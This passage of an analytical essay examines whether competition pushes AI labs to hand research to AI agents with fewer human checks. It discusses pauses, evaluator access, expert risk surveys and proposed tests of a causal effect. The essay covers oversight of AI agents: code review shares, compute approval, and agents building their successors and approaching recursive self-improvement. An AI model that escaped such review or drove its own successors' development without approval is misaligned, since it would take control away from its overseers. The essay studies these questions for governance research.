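Competition should push labs harder if an early lead is likely to last. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's May 2026 essay *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. In it, the company expects that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself" once models help build their successors. A lead like that is the kind of prize that makes delegation attractive in the two-lab game.

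However, Anthropic's essay is about competition between the United States and China. It contrasts a future in which democracies have a commanding lead with one in which China is competitive near the frontier, and in it Anthropic urges policymakers to restrict China's access to chips and American models. This is a reason for Anthropic to want American labs to stay ahead of China, but not to beat OpenAI. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticizes the company for stating its beliefs about this contest more confidently than the facts support.

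Experts outside the labs also worry about racing. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. The experts gave competitive dynamics a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts saw a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that competition would lead to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

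The experts were more hopeful about precautions. They estimated that five risks would each still have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if people took pragmatic measures against them, and competitive dynamics was not among them. They apparently think it is easier to make a race less dangerous than to deal with dangerous capabilities or AI-enabled weapons, both of which stayed above 10%.

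These ratings can't establish that competition makes labs delegate more. Saeri and colleagues defined the risk as a race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems, so the experts rated a risk whose definition already included a causal link. The definition also groups companies with countries and concerns releases more than internal research. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

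### Holding back alone

Competition doesn't prevent every pause. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training and tests on their own in 2026, without waiting for rivals to do the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause model training.

Competition may still limit how long pauses last and what they cover. A lab with no rivals might have paused for months, or had people review more of the agents' research as well. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both said to be working on more powerful models even as they took steps to pause training.

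Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a release over safety concerns and implied that no industry-wide slowdown was necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If Meta lost money by waiting, the delay is evidence that a lab can be careful without an agreement. But it doesn't show whether Meta reduced its use of agents, and Zuckerberg had a reason to present individual caution as sufficient, since an industry-wide slowdown would have restricted his company too.

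Labs can also withhold a model from customers while using it themselves. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk's view that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A lab that did this would look restrained to outsiders while its best agents kept building their successors.

Competition for staff and customers can make labs more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices won them over. He says those companies almost always take more interest in a practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. He also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

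Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that sometimes it doesn't. He also worries that a company trying to set an example for the others has to stay near the front, which makes everyone go faster. Amodei acknowledges the same tension and says that a race to the bottom on safety is "very real."

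### Which commitments the labs have kept

Amodei's September essay proposed that each lab give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that governments coordinate internationally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to giving evaluators this access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk wrote "Dario is right." *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a post in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

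Anthropic had partly kept its promise by 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions without revealing the redacted content. The biosecurity organization SecureBio has much less access and needs permission to publish.

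On the same date, UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* still described OpenAI's commitment as a promise. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, had signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations. In December, Mowshowitz praised labs for letting evaluators in but said the labs had not given them the full access promised.

The labs' reason for withholding information is some evidence that competition affects safety decisions. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though CNA says Anthropic became more open during its talks with evaluators. A lab with no rivals would have few trade secrets to protect. It might still want to hide embarrassing findings, so it matters that METR has the right to question redactions publicly.

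Nobody has made an equally specific commitment to slow down. Amodei wrote that labs "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI, but he committed Anthropic only to the evaluators. He also said some forms of coordination on pace would need government support. METR found no slowdown at Anthropic in an assessment that ended nearly seven weeks after his essay appeared. Seven weeks may be too short for a policy change to show up in benchmark scores, and Amodei didn't promise that Anthropic would slow down alone.

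Anthropic acted alone on the step that slows its work only a little, but asked others to join it on the step that slows its work a lot. We would expect this from a lab under competitive pressure, but also from one that simply preferred to keep going.

### When pressure is an excuse

If leaders would remove the same checks even without a rival, competition didn't cause the decision, and citing it is an excuse. A leader who removes the checks only because they fear a rival is still responding to competition, even if the fear is exaggerated.

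One way to tell whether a company is responding to competition or using it as an excuse is to see whether it supports rules that would remove the pressure. An executive who used rivals as an excuse would have good reason to oppose a limit that applied to everyone. But in his November essay, Amodei calls for legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement," along with mandatory evaluators and risk assessments. Mowshowitz adds that Amodei opposes weakening companies' existing liability for harm. These positions are some evidence that Amodei means what he says about pressure.

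But a leading company may gain from a limit that makes it harder for others to catch up. A company also risks little by announcing support for a law that is unlikely to pass, and President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins." The Algorithmic Bridge notes that some people read Amodei's September essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's share offering. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development. Anthropic's position would be harder to explain as marketing if the company supported a particular bill with penalties that would hurt it, or made a sacrifice that its rivals did not match.

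The evidence that rivals influence labs' decisions about pausing is moderately strong, mainly because Anthropic's policy on pausing takes rivals into account. The evidence that rivals lead labs to give agents more autonomy is weaker. It is mostly testimony, and the known reasons for handing coding and routine experiments to agents would be almost as strong without competition. If competition makes a large difference, it is more likely to be in the review and approval of agents' work, where delegation saves time but reduces safety.

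### Comparisons that would show a causal effect

To test whether competition increases delegation, a researcher could follow one model that a lab already uses and compare the checks on it before and after a rival releases a strong model. These checks could include how much computing power the model may use without approval and how many of its code changes people read. Counting agents would mislead, because the number could also rise if the lab introduced a better model of its own at around the same time.

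Suppose people read 40% of a model's code changes, and the share falls by one percentage point a week as the lab comes to trust the model. After four weeks the share is 36%. A rival then releases a strong model, and four weeks later the share is 28%, four points below the 32% that the earlier trend predicted. At another lab, which has little to fear from the release, the share falls from 40% to 36% and then to 31% over the same periods, one point below the trend. The cause of that extra point, such as a new review tool, may have affected both labs. Subtracting it leaves an estimated competition effect of three points. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison, and it works only if the two labs would have followed similar trends without the release.

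A single release would be weak evidence that competition is the cause. If checks fell faster than usual after eight of ten releases, chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided about one time in 18. Labs also release models so often that there may be few weeks without a release to compare with. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both released major models in September 2026.

A rival's setback would allow the opposite comparison. If competition causes a lab to drop checks, the lab should restore some of them when its closest rival falls behind. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are poor test cases, because other labs also learned about the danger from the incidents that led to them. Amodei wrote that every company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. If Anthropic had then added checks, it might have done so because it feared its own agents, not because OpenAI had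 slowed down. A power failure at a rival's data centre that delayed its work would make a better test.

A joint limit on every lab would change the pressure even more. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain work when a model fails. Other developers would then pause related work, and all would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. A researcher could check whether the labs restored human review that the agreement did not require. If they did, they had probably been leaving people out for the sake of speed. If they kept using agents for those reviews, lower cost would be a better explanation.

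Even a joint limit on speed would leave some doubt, because it removes the advantage of hurrying both for a lab that fears its rivals and for one that wants to cure diseases sooner. A rival's setback separates these motives, because it reduces the fear of losing without making cures any less urgent. The two tests would be more informative together. But a joint limit may need a change in the law first, since Felstead lists restrictions on output among the antitrust concerns that joint safety work raises.

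Researchers could run a simpler experiment without waiting for any of these events. They could describe a research project to lab employees and ask whether an agent should be allowed to start a large training run without approval. Half would read that the nearest rival is one month behind, and half that it is a year behind, with everything else the same. With 200 people in each group, a difference of about ten percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The decision would be hypothetical, but random assignment would isolate the effect of how far behind the rival is, which none of the public statements can do.

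METR's staff at Anthropic may be able to collect better evidence by recording when the company removes a check and what reason the people responsible give at the time. They would also need similar records from a second lab, because one company's files can't show what a lab under less pressure would have done with the same agents.
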